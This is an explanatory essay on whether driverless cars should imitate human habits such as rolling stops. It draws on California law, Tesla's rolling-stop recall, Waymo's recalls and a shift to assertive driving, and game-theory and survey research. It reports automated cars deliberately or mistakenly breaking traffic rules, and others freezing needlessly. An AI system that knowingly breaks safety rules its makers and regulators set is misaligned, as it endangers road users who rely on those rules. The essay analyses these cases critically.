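# Should driverless cars copy human driving habits such as rolling through red lights?

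## What the question is and how a driverless car decides at a signal

In a driverless car, an automated system does all the driving within its permitted area, and no person is responsible for watching the road. Several thousand now work as taxis in American cities, alongside human drivers who routinely bend small traffic rules. The companies that write the software have to decide whether their cars should do the same.

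At a quiet four-way stop in California, in daylight, with nobody on the crosswalks, a human driver might slow to walking pace, look both ways and roll across without stopping. A few seconds later, a driverless car arrives with the same clear view. Its software can either roll the car through as the human did or stop it completely at the line, which takes a second or two longer and may puzzle the driver behind.

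In December 2025, Benjamin Wittes, editor in chief of the legal publication Lawfare, took his first ride with Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. The car came to a complete stop at every stop sign on the way from San Francisco to Palo Alto, which Wittes (2025) called "unnecessary and silly" in *The Situation*. He writes that every human driver knows a stop sign really means slowing to a near-stop, looking in all directions and being ready to halt, but California's statute does not include that interpretation.

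### What California law requires

Section 21453 of the California Vehicle Code requires a driver facing a steady red light to stop at the limit line (the line painted across the lane before the junction), before the crosswalk if there is no line, or before the intersection if there is neither. The driver must stay stopped until the signal changes, except to make certain turns. After a full stop, and unless a sign forbids it, the driver may turn right, or turn left from one one-way street onto another, while yielding to pedestrians in the crosswalk and to any vehicle close enough to be an immediate hazard. This exception doesn't apply to a movement governed by a red arrow. A right turn on red is therefore usually legal in California, but the common rolling turn is illegal because the driver doesn't stop first.

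The rule for a yellow light is looser than the rule for a red. Under section 21452 of the California Vehicle Code, yellow warns that the green is ending or that red comes next, and the section doesn't order drivers to stop. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* tells drivers to stop if they can do so safely and otherwise to cross with caution. A car therefore disobeys the red if it crosses the line even a tenth of a second after the change, but not if it crosses on yellow and the red comes on while it is halfway over.

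For stop signs, section 22450 of the California Vehicle Code lists the same stopping places in the same order: the line, the crosswalk, then the edge of the intersecting road. It sets no minimum time. Under that wording, a driver can comply by halting for half a second, but not by crossing at 2 mph, however carefully they look. At a four-way stop, the handbook gives priority to the first vehicle to arrive, or to the vehicle on the right if there is a tie.

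The duty to obey a signal also has exceptions. Under section 21462 of the California Vehicle Code, it does not apply when a police or traffic officer directs otherwise, when disobeying is necessary to avoid a collision, or in other emergencies. A perfectly law-abiding car would therefore cross a red light if an officer waved it on, and wait at a green light if an officer held it back. Such a car is hard to build. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars in November 2026, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, partly because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A recall is a maker's formal remedy for a safety defect, and for software it may be just an update sent over the air. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, added that the person waving the car through a red light may not be an officer.

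### Three acts and three kinds of copying

"Rolling a red" can mean three different things. The first is turning right on red without a full stop, where the driver slows, glances left and goes. The turn itself would have been legal a second later. This is called a rolling stop, as is passing a stop sign without halting. The second is entering just after the light changes from yellow to red, when the driver could have stopped. The third is driving straight through a light that has been red for some time, across traffic that has a green. The second and third are very different acts, but both count as red-light running, which means entering a junction after the signal has turned red where no rule permits it. Wittes's argument concerns stop signs and does not extend to crossing on an established red.

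"Copying human drivers" is an equally loose phrase, and much of what people mean by it breaks no law. Human drivers start promptly when their turn comes and creep forward to see past a parked van. Fortune (2015) noted that edging forward at a four-way intersection also shows other drivers which way a car is about to go. A driverless car without these habits can get stuck. The Week recounted a 2009 test in which a Google car could not get through a four-way stop because its software kept waiting for the human drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward. A driverless car can legally stop fully at the line, creep forward, and then go when its turn comes.

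Copying human driving can also mean adjusting to other drivers' bad habits without breaking the law. In Pittsburgh, drivers customarily let one oncoming car turn left in front of them when the light turns green. Carnegie Mellon University taught its test cars to wait a second or more after the light changes for the intersection to clear, according to Claims Journal's *Teaching Self-Driving Cars Quirky Rules of the Road a Challenge*.

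Other choices arise where the rules are vague or conflict. "Stop, if you can do so safely" leaves much to judgment when the light turns yellow 30 metres ahead on a wet road. A pedestrian who has almost reached the far kerb poses a similar problem. SFist (2025) reported that Waymo's cars had begun to roll forward at that moment, a manoeuvre it described as common among humans but technically against the rules. The handbook tells drivers to give pedestrians enough time to cross safely, but it doesn't specify how close to the kerb a pedestrian must be before a car may move.

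The remaining category is plain violation, where the rule is clear, the driver could easily comply and there is no emergency, but the driver breaks the rule anyway. Examples include the stop-sign roll in the opening scene and a right turn on red without stopping. People disagree most about this category, and those who favour a great deal of copying often stop short of it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, a review of research on how drivers negotiate with one another, warn that a car which rigidly waits three seconds at a stop sign will leave other drivers wondering why it doesn't move. They want driverless cars to understand the unwritten norms of the road, but they emphasise that they are not claiming the cars should violate traffic regulations. Waymo's public position is similar. It has made its cars more "confidently assertive", but it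 told the reporter Katherine Bindley, whose interview appears in WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), that it has no intention of making them bend rules.

### From sensors to a movement

A driverless car decides what to do at a junction in three steps, sensing, prediction and planning, which it repeats many times a second. First, software uses data from cameras, and in many cars also radar and laser rangefinders, to work out where the limit line is, what colour the signal shows, and where every nearby car, cyclist and pedestrian is and how fast each is moving. It then estimates what each of those road users will do over the next few seconds, for instance whether a car on the cross street will slow for its own red light. Finally, it compares the movements open to the car (hold at the line, creep, turn) and selects one, weighing the risk of collision,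 the traffic rules and progress toward the destination. Some developers train a single neural network to do all three steps at once.

Before a driverless car turns right on red, its sensing system has to detect the circular red signal and check for a sign that forbids the turn. The planner then stops the car. If a cyclist is approaching from the left and the prediction system estimates that the bicycle will cross the car's path in two seconds, the planner keeps the car stopped until the cyclist has passed and the crosswalk is empty. A failure at any step can produce a violation, and a bystander may be unable to tell whether the software misread the signal, predicted that the cyclist would turn off, or gave too little weight to making a full stop.

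Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how a change in one step can cause an error in another. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Waymo's cars did stop, but in the autumn of 2025 some then drove on while the lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, explains the cause. Waymo had long designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated August 20 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended. After the change, some cars waiting at a school bus had detected it and had a rule for it, but wrongly calculated that they were blocking it. The planner moved them off because it ranked clearing the way above staying stopped. Police issued 12 citations,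 no car hit anyone, and Waymo's fix removed that ranking for school buses with flashing lights.

The planner's preferences can come from both written rules and recorded human driving. Engineers write rules such as an instruction to stop at the line when the signal is red. Developers can also use imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. They can combine the two by using written rules to limit the learned behaviour.

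### Designed, learned and mistaken violations

Violations, like the rest of a car's conduct, can have more than one source. The clearest example of a designed violation is the "rolling stop", a function named by Tesla's engineers that the company sent to some customers' cars in October 2020. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the seven conditions under which it worked. The driver had to have the function switched on. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h), with no relevant moving cars detected near the intersection, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road entering the junction needed a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car made a complete stop. The junction in the opening scene would probably have met all seven.

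Tesla agreed to disable the function in January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA, in a recall of 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no crash or injury connected with the function. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said "there were no safety issues" and that the car merely slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear, as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. According to the recall filing, the function allowed nearly three times that speed and could increase the risk of a collision.

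A car can also learn a violation from its training data. Suppose a developer trains a system on thousands of recorded right turns on red, and in most of them the driver slowed to 3 mph but never stopped. The system may learn to do the same, though no engineer wrote an instruction to skip the stop or wanted one. Because there is no line of code to delete, the developer has to change the examples, penalise the behaviour in training, or add a written rule that overrides it. If the company notices the habit and leaves it in place, the violation starts to look designed.

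A mistaken violation is one that the system's own makers count as an error. Examples include the school-bus case and the Waymo cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones, which led to a recall in July 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the zone. Nobody defends such mistakes as good driving, so they have little bearing on whether a car *should* copy people, but they matter a great deal when counting violations because a tally of red lights run will mix errors with choices.

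Outsiders often cannot tell whether a car ran a red light because it misread the signal or because it copied human drivers. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. The agency's *ODI Resume* (2025) cites 18 complaints and one media report of cars that failed to stay stopped at a red light, failed to stop fully or misread the signal. It also lists six crashes in which a car entered the junction against the red, in at least some cases after stopping completely. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. This cluster looks more like a fault in reading a particular signal than a habit copied from human drivers, which should show up everywhere, but the agency gave no cause.

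### Driverless cars and driver assistance systems

The Tesla cases above involve a driver assistance system, which steers and brakes while a human driver must supervise. Tesla now sells the software as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and classes it as Level 2 on the scale set by the engineering body SAE. When NHTSA opened the investigation, it said the driver stays fully responsible at all times, including for obeying traffic law. The agency estimated that about 2.9 million Teslas had the software.

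If a Waymo car's planner sends it into a junction on red, there is no one in the driver's seat to brake. Waymo operates in 13 areas of the United States, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Since the company suspended freeway trips in November 2026, its cars have worked mostly on local roads, where the stop signs and signals are.

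Tesla now offers supervised software in customers' cars and also runs a driverless taxi service named Robotaxi. NHTSA put the Robotaxi fleet at about 1,000 vehicles, though Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, cautioned that some may not be in active use. A statement about "Teslas running red lights" can therefore refer to either kind of system. Evidence about supervised cars applies only partly to driverless ones, since a supervising human may have prevented some violations and failed to prevent others.

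### The main positions

Some people, including Wittes, think a driverless car should drive as the people around it do, even committing small violations when the way is clear. Others think it should obey every signal and copy human drivers only in lawful matters of style. A middle position would let the car break a rule only in cases its makers or regulators have set out in advance, using a rule hierarchy (an ordering of driving rules that shows which gives way when two conflict) to decide. Another proposal is to require the car to obey the law but change the law itself, for example by legalising a slow roll at certain intersections. Jalopnik's *Tesla's FSD Beta's Driving Modes Bring Up Interesting Ethical Issues* raised this option while Tesla's rolling stop was still in use.

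## The case for driving like the people around you

The case for copying human drivers rests on four claims. Other road users can more easily predict a car that moves the way they are used to. A car that drives too cautiously holds up traffic. People take advantage of a car that always gives way. And passengers prefer a car that drives like a person. The companies' own engineers and managers have argued much of this case, starting a decade before Wittes complained about stop signs.

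### From Google's 2015 plan to Waymo's new style

In 2015 Google's driverless-car project, which later became Waymo, set out to make its cars drive more like people. Fortune, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, said the plan was for the cars to cut corners, creep at stop signs and pause less often. It did not say whether they would stop at the line before creeping, which determines whether the creep is legal. Previously, the cars had stopped completely at stop signs and braked for even minor threats. Chris Urmson, who led the project, said that July that the prototypes were "a little more cautious than they need to be". Fortune suggested that this caution might explain why human drivers kept rear-ending them.

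Waymo's cars stayed polite for years afterwards. If one reached a stop sign at the same time as another car, it would let the other driver go first, according to *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), the Wall Street Journal article that drew wide attention to the change of style. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company adopted a "confidently assertive" style because cars that are too passive become disruptive, and because it needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. Assertive driving means taking one's turn, closing gaps and moving off promptly, and it may or may not break a traffic law.

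William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, had been documenting the new behaviour and took a San Francisco Chronicle reporter on a ride to see it. According to SFist, Riggs noticed "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness from the vehicles", including manoeuvres he called tentatively evasive.

Riders and bystanders told Bindley much the same, but with mixed feelings. Jennifer Jeffries had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024. She used to avoid them for trips downtown because she had once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now thinks they get around as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass other cars closely enough to startle her. Sophia Yen, who followed two Waymos through a tunnel as they zigzagged between lanes, compared them to an aggressive New York taxi driver.

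The evidence that the cars now break traffic law is weaker than this suggests. Bindley reports one illegal U-turn, which police in San Bruno saw, and one rolling stop, which San Francisco resident Cossette Drossler heard about from a friend. Waymo replied that it designs its cars to come to a full stop. Bindley also describes a Waymo at a four-way stop that set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Wilkins's retelling on the technology site Futurism, *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, lists running red lights among the behaviours the Journal observed, but the Journal article doesn't report any car doing so. Wilkins also mentions a Waymo that drove through a red light and into a police standoff that week. He attributes this to the new driving style but gives no evidence for that.

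None of the company statements in these accounts defends driving through a red light. Ludwick says the cars are meant to respect the rules of the road, but that the rules sometimes conflict, as when a car can only get past a stopped delivery truck by crossing a double yellow line. Musk defended Tesla's rolling stop in 2022, but that function worked only at all-way stop signs.

### Whether familiar driving is easier to predict

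David Margines, another product manager at Waymo, told the Chronicle that "Being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable". On this view, the car blends in by driving as people expect other humans to drive. Margines also said Waymo's data showed that the more human behaviour had made the cars safer, though SFist noted that it had not seen the data.

At a four-way stop, drivers expect whoever arrived first to go within a second or so. If a driverless car arrives first but waits longer, the driver on its left may reasonably conclude that it is giving way and start to cross, just as the car's software classifies the junction as clear. The driverless car could avoid this confusion by moving promptly.

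Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument from engineering in *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*. People on the road expect certain patterns, such as a slight change of speed that signals a willingness to cooperate, and they can understand a car that reproduces them. The paper calls red-light running "pretty normal but dangerous", so its idea of human-like driving doesn't include everything humans do. When the researchers tested their human-like planner in a driving simulator, it lengthened the shortest time gap to other vehicles by 41.8% and still raised average speed by 2.5%.

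Some evidence supports the claim that people struggle to tell what automated cars will do. Participants in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) shared a road with human-driven and automated vehicles, and several complained that the automated ones' intentions were unclear. Some said they would overtake such a car to get away from it, while others hung back. But one participant called the human-driven cars normal and the automated ones "aggressive, reckless", a problem that a bolder driving style might have made worse.

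Marc Schreiber's experience also complicates the argument. He was on a crosswalk in San Francisco, walking past the front of a waiting Waymo, and the car began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared it. Many human drivers do this, but it surprised Schreiber because he had learned to expect something else from a Waymo. He told Bindley that he liked the cars better when they followed traffic law strictly. People can learn to predict any consistent habit, including "it always stops", if they recognise the car and have met it before. An out-of-town driver who comes up behind one for the first time has had no chance to learn, and copying local habits would help that driver most.

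The predictability claim is therefore a good argument for moving off promptly and edging forward visibly, but a weaker one for skipping the stop. Drivers waiting on the other roads mainly need to know who is going next, and a car that stops briefly and then goes makes that clear.

### Blocked traffic and blocked ambulances

Driverless cars can hold people up. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people aged 19 to 29 who had used driverless taxis in Chinese cities, and took 22 rides themselves. One rider remembered a car that kept letting others go first and didn't move for more than 30 minutes. Another was in a taxi that met a second driverless taxi at a turn, and neither moved for ten or twenty minutes. The rider guessed that each was waiting for the other to go first. The same rider was also once in a car that put on its hazard lights and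 stopped in the middle of the road for what looked like a bag puffed up by the wind.

No traffic law requires a car to wait half an hour for a gap or to stop for a bag, although these stories are often told as examples of excessive obedience. In the first case, the software seems to have required more certainty than city traffic ever offers. In the second, neither system seems to have recognized what the other was doing, and in the third, the software probably misjudged an object. A system that interpreted the scene better could have driven on in all three cases without breaking a rule.

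One complaint in the interviews was that driverless taxis obey traffic rules that human drivers break. A rider in Chongqing said a human taxi driver would make a quick illegal U-turn, while a driverless taxi drives perhaps another kilometre to find a legal one. This delays the passenger but doesn't block anyone. Jeffries's wait behind the double-parked car is harder to classify, since the driverless car may have been obeying a lane marking or may have misjudged the parked car as about to leave.

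The most serious kind of obstruction is blocking emergency crews. NHTSA has recorded multiple incidents in which driverless cars drove into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and fire engines, according to Long Yue's article *US Regulator Warns: Robotaxis Pose a "Danger" to the Public* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The agency also found that the cars could not reliably recognise traffic cones, flashing warning lights, smoke or flames. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, wrote to tell the companies to prioritise the problem, and said that driverless cars must respond to police instructions as well as human drivers do.

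The failures NHTSA lists are failures to recognise what is going on, and obeying the law too strictly can hardly explain them. Traffic law requires drivers to make way for an ambulance, and California's excuses a driver from obeying a signal when an officer directs otherwise. A car that recognised when these rules applied and obeyed them would get out of the way.

Copying could help here because the humans nearby usually do understand the scene, and I think this is the strongest argument for the view.

 

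Landolfi and Dragan (2018), in *Social Cohesion in Autonomous Driving*, turned this idea into an algorithm. Their car normally picks the movement that scores best on avoiding collisions, keeping its lane and so on. They add a penalty for moving differently from the cars around it. For each feature of the traffic, such as speed or direction, the software takes the average across a group of nearby cars, measures how far its own planned movement departs from that average, and divides by the variance within the group:

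penalty = β × (distance from the group's average) ÷ (variance within the group)

The constant β sets how much conformity matters overall. If the other drivers are all doing different things, the variance is large and the penalty is tiny, so the car follows its own plan. If they are all doing the same thing, the variance is small and the penalty can outweigh almost everything else.

In simulation, the car pulled over for an ambulance because every human driver was pulling over, although nobody had programmed it to do so. It also swerved around a stalled car that its sensors had missed. But when the three cars ahead all left the highway, it followed them down the wrong exit, and when everyone else was speeding, it sped too. The penalty doesn't distinguish the habits worth copying from the rest. If every car ahead rolled through a stop sign, the same formula would presumably make this one do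 the same, unless its designers gave stopping enough weight.

### A car that always yields

According to the exploitation argument, a perfectly considerate car will lose every contest for road space. Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) explains this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A pedestrian and a car at a crossing play a milder version. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes Millard-Ball's description of the pedestrian's calculation, "what are the odds of survival?" Pedestrians usually give way today, even where they have priority, because they have far more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted.

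Let G be what the pedestrian gains by going first, p the chance that the car will not yield, and H the harm if it doesn't. The pedestrian steps out when

G > p × H

Suppose, for illustration, that going first saves a pedestrian 10 seconds, and that the pedestrian would give up a million seconds, about twelve days, to avoid being hit. If one human driver in 10,000 would fail to yield, stepping out carries an expected loss of 100 seconds, so the pedestrian waits. If the chance for a driverless car is one in a million, the expected loss is one second, and the pedestrian goes. The break-even point is one in 100,000. This calculation counts the 10 seconds as saved even when the car fails to yield, but that makes almost no difference when the chance of failure is small.

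As p falls toward zero, so does p × H, however terrible the harm would be. Any gain then makes stepping out worthwhile, and on a busy street there is always another pedestrian who could save a few seconds, so the car may never get across. Millard-Ball acknowledges a physical limit, which is that the car needs enough distance to brake. Nobody can safely step out three metres in front of a car doing 30 mph.

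Charles Fox, a roboticist at the University of Lincoln, and his colleagues have modelled how a car and a pedestrian should decide who goes first. In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018), the two approach the crossing point in a series of turns, and at each turn both choose to go slow or fast. Going slow loses time, but if neither slows, they collide, which is far worse for both. Fox and colleagues found that when each side can signal only through its position, the best strategy for both includes some chance of a collision. In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) conclude that a car that always yields will make no progress through a stream of pedestrians, whereas a small, credible chance of not yielding leads some of them to wait.

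Taken literally, this would require a company to build a car that occasionally does not brake for a person. But Fox and colleagues suggest that other forms of signalling might reduce the chance of a collision, and Camara and Fox think a milder threat, such as coming uncomfortably close, could replace the threat of being hit.

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested the model on a real, small self-driving vehicle that chose its speed according to the game. Each of 27 people crossed in front of it 20 times. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, the pedestrians had to take tiny steps to match, and a safety operator on board could stop it at any time. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested encounters. Almost nobody yielded at four metres and nearly everyone had yielded by the end, which is roughly the pattern the model predicts. But the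 penalty that best fitted their behaviour was worth only 3 seconds of their time. People who feared injury would have put it vastly higher, so the pedestrians were probably protecting their personal space or trusting the operator. The experiment also didn't include a vehicle that always yields for comparison, so it can't show how much the threat helped.

Perhaps its most telling result was unintended. The operator had to make three emergency stops, and the people involved all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. This illustrates the exploitation argument, though with only three cases.

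Drivers may exploit driverless cars as well. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) compared 706 cases of a human driver cutting in ahead of a Waymo with 3,172 cases of one cutting in ahead of another human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of a human-driven car. The difference remained when they compared only cases with similar speeds (7.51 against 9.25 metres).

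Those two metres may not mean much. Very tight cut-ins, under 5 metres, were rarer in front of Waymos (9.1% against 14.4%). In 91.4% of the Waymo cases the gap wasn't closing when the driver cut in, which makes a short gap less dangerous. Alhuraish and colleagues also suggest an innocent explanation, that drivers correctly expect a Waymo to brake reliably and so need less room. And the data come from 2021, when Waymos still drove in the old polite style, so we can't use them to judge whether the assertive style has changed anything.

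Whether people exploit driverless cars also seems to depend on what kind of drivers they are. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) cites earlier research in which aggressive drivers were the most likely to do so, and another study in which only people who trusted the technology followed driverless cars more closely.

Even if the problem is real, breaking signals is an odd remedy. Rolling through an empty four-way stop deters no one, because there are no pedestrians to see it. A car that sometimes ran red lights would make pedestrians more careful, but it would frighten the ones crossing lawfully on their own signal. It would be more useful for the car to take its turn when it has priority, while still braking for anyone who steps out. Pedestrians could still take some advantage of that braking, and Millard-Ball isn't sure this would be a bad thing. Cities could respond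 with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or accept slower cars and give more of the street to people on foot.

### What passengers prefer

If passengers wanted a car to drive as they do, companies would have a commercial reason to copy human habits. *Should my automated car drive as I do?* (Delmas, Camps and Lemercier, 2023) reports that earlier studies tend to find benefits, such as greater comfort, when an automated car mimics its user's style. Other experiments suggest that people are poor judges of their own driving style.

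Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. The students later rode as passengers with four driving styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another student's and their own, which was disguised. On average they preferred a style significantly more defensive than their own. Yet on each task between 80% and 93% of them chose the style they believed was closest to theirs, and about half (46% to 67%, depending on the task) were wrong about which style that was. On one task, though, which involved changing lanes around a slowing car, several students had left so much room when driving that they found their own style too cautious as passengers.

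A larger survey points the same way. Craig and Nojoumian's *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?* asked 352 people how they drove and how they would want a self-driving car to drive, then scored both sets of answers from 0 (cautious) to 1 (aggressive). The average was 0.48 for their own driving and 0.38 for the car's. People who said they trusted the technology wanted a car that drove much as they did, while those who distrusted it wanted a calmer one. Demand for a bolder style might therefore grow as people get used to driverless cars, but the survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show that anyone's preference would change. In a simulator experiment, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), participants again misidentified their own style, and they generally rated their own style below a passive one.

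Landolfi and Dragan's work gives the strongest support for copying. They showed people videos of their conforming car and an ordinary one, and most preferred the conforming car. Because the ordinary car had crashed into a stalled vehicle in one video, they ran a second survey without that scene. In that survey, 83% would rather ride in the conforming car and 91% would rather share the road with it, even though it sped and took the wrong exit. The reported statistics imply only 12 participants, so these figures amount to ten and eleven people. Participants were also judging the car's behavior as a whole, which included making way for an ambulance, and no scene showed a stop sign or a red light.

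One of Deng and He's interviewees, a 28-year-old who had used driverless taxis in Guangzhou, complained that the car didn't dare compete for lanes, so other drivers cut in front of it. He said he would never choose one when in a hurry. But he also praised driverless taxis for following the rules very strictly and never getting into arguments with other drivers. He seems to want a car that is firmer but still obeys the law, and the two are compatible. The rider who complained about the U-turn went further and wanted a car that could "slightly bend" the rules in some situations, but only within a clear boundary and when passengers were safe.

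### How much of this requires breaking the law

Critics of copying can grant most of the above and still insist on a full stop, which takes perhaps a second longer than rolling through at 2 mph. Much of the irritation with driverless cars comes from them waiting another three seconds after the stop or giving up their turn, and Waymo can fix that while keeping the full stop. It can also fix how its cars take gaps in traffic and pull over for ambulances.

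Some of the gains do require breaking traffic law. A car that obeys the law can't keep up with speeding traffic, make the quick U-turn that the rider in Chongqing wanted, or satisfy a driver behind who expects it to roll through an empty junction. Drossler, for example, rolls through stop signs when she thinks it's safe, and she doesn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo making a complete stop in a quiet neighbourhood with no one around. But she doesn't entirely trust the car to judge when rolling through would be safe.

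## The case for obeying every signal

People often want the car to stop every time because, like Drossler, they doubt its judgement. But strict obedience would have some merit even if that judgement were excellent, because signals also protect people who can't check it.

### What drivers on the green rely on

A driver approaching a green light doesn't negotiate with the cars on the cross street. In their review of how drivers interact, Wang and colleagues say that two drivers on different arms of a signalised junction usually don't influence each other at all, since one goes on green while the other waits at red. The light replaces the glances, waves and guesses they would otherwise need, and it works even if they never see each other.

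Suppose a woman is driving toward a green light at 35 mph, or nearly 16 metres a second. If she takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road, she will travel about 41 metres before she stops. If a driverless car enters from the side when she is 30 metres away, she can't stop in time, so she depends on cross traffic obeying its red light.

The company might answer that its car would cross only after calculating that nobody was coming. Her safety would then depend entirely on that calculation, and she wouldn't know it. The same goes for a blind pedestrian who steps out when the crossing signal sounds.

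The coordination argument is much weaker at an all-way stop. No one there has a green light, so no one should be driving through at 35 mph. A car that rolls through at walking pace when no one else is present takes no one's turn. A two-way stop is more like a red light because traffic on the main road doesn't stop. The law already lets cars turn right on red after stopping, so drivers on the cross street have to expect them. A rolling turn is riskiest for pedestrians crossing in front of the car on their own signal, who count on the driver having paused to look.

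### A few seconds against a rare crash

Rolling through a red light saves only a second or two, so even a very small added risk of death can outweigh the benefit. Suppose that a roll saves two seconds and that a person killed in a crash would otherwise have lived another 40 years, or about 1.26 billion seconds. Rolling then loses more time than it saves if it adds more than one death per 630 million rolls. Counting injuries would make this threshold stricter, while counting the time saved by drivers queuing behind would relax it a little.

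Drivers can't learn from experience whether their own rolling meets a standard like this. Someone who rolls through ten stop signs a day for 50 years will do it about 180,000 times. They could easily never crash, even if the risk were hundreds of times higher than the time saved could justify. Drossler may be right that she rolls only when it's safe, but she couldn't tell that from a clean record.

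Taken alone, though, this argument would rule out too much. Similar arithmetic might condemn driving at 30 mph wherever 20 mph would save a life, yet every road authority accepts some danger in exchange for speed. The argument also gives no reason to forbid a particular roll if it really adds no risk. A better objection is that a company that designs its cars to roll saves its passengers two seconds by putting people on the crosswalk at risk. A speed limit also trades safety for speed, but a public body makes that trade on everyone's behalf.

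### One decision in thousands of cars

If one driverless car passes a stopped school bus, it is reasonable to conclude that thousands of others would do the same, a conclusion nobody draws about human drivers. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the memo that opened the federal investigation, cites a single media report from Atlanta. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had occurred.

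Waymo's later recall filing with NHTSA supported this. Waymo released the faulty software broadly in mid-September 2025, and the first known incident happened on 22 September. The recall covered 3,067 cars, all of which Waymo considered defective.

A deliberate roll would spread in the same way. Suppose the cars meet two stop signs per mile. At two million miles a week, they would make four million stops. If rolling through them added one collision per ten million stops, the fleet would have about 21 extra collisions a year. The engineer who approved the change might have watched thousands of test runs without seeing a collision.

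Four million rolls through red lights by human drivers would cause as many collisions as four million by driverless cars, if the risk per roll were the same. But human misjudgements vary from driver to driver, whereas a software fault recurs wherever the same conditions do. If low sun hides a cyclist from one car, it may hide cyclists from every car in the fleet that evening, and the company's tests may have missed the problem for the same reason.

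Shared software also makes faults easier to correct. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports that Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. No one can update human drivers this way, and they commit the vast majority of the thousands of school-bus violations in Austin, according to the same article. A 2025 survey cited by School Bus Fleet put illegal passings nationwide at about 39.3 million in a year.

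Waymo's corrections haven't always worked, however. Its cars were still passing school buses in Austin in January 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, a comment on a new federal inquiry, the safety researcher Philip Koopman wrote that the recall had failed to fully address the problem. Problems also persisted in freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) records a recall of up to 3,871 vehicles, yet Rivers reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury.

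A fleet can also fail all at once without trying to bend any rule. School Bus Fleet reports that during a blackout in San Francisco, hundreds of Waymos stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles. So the scale argument is a reason to be careful with any choice that thousands of cars will share, including a choice to be cautious. It still favours stopping at a stop line, because a million needless two-second stops would waste about 23 days of people's time in total, while a million misjudged rolls would probably injure people.

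### Copying violations without the reasons for them

Many human violations happen because the driver is tired, late or looking at a phone. Software doesn't get tired or check its messages, and nobody proposes that it should miss red lights as if it did. Haste can still be a factor, since the passenger may be late and a company earns more when its cars finish trips sooner. The violations someone might want to copy are the deliberate ones.

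In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) estimated how many of today's crashes would remain if driverless cars perceived the road better than people do and were never drunk or asleep, but otherwise made the same mistakes and took the same risks. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers.

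Their data came from a federal survey of crash causes. In a later talk, *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, Mueller (2022) describes the sample as 5,471 police-reported crashes from 2005 to 2007, weighted to represent about 2.19 million nationally. Every crash happened between 6 a.m. and midnight and led to an ambulance call and at least one towed vehicle. The researchers used the case files to sort the driver's part in each crash into five classes.

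| Class of error | Examples | Share of all crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, a blocked view, noticing a hazard too late | 23% (crashes with no other class of error) |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, falling asleep | 10% |
| Planning and deciding | Speeding, illegal manoeuvres, following too closely | 41% |
| Execution and performance | A wrong or clumsy evasive manoeuvre | 23% |
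| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or another driver's intentions | 17% |

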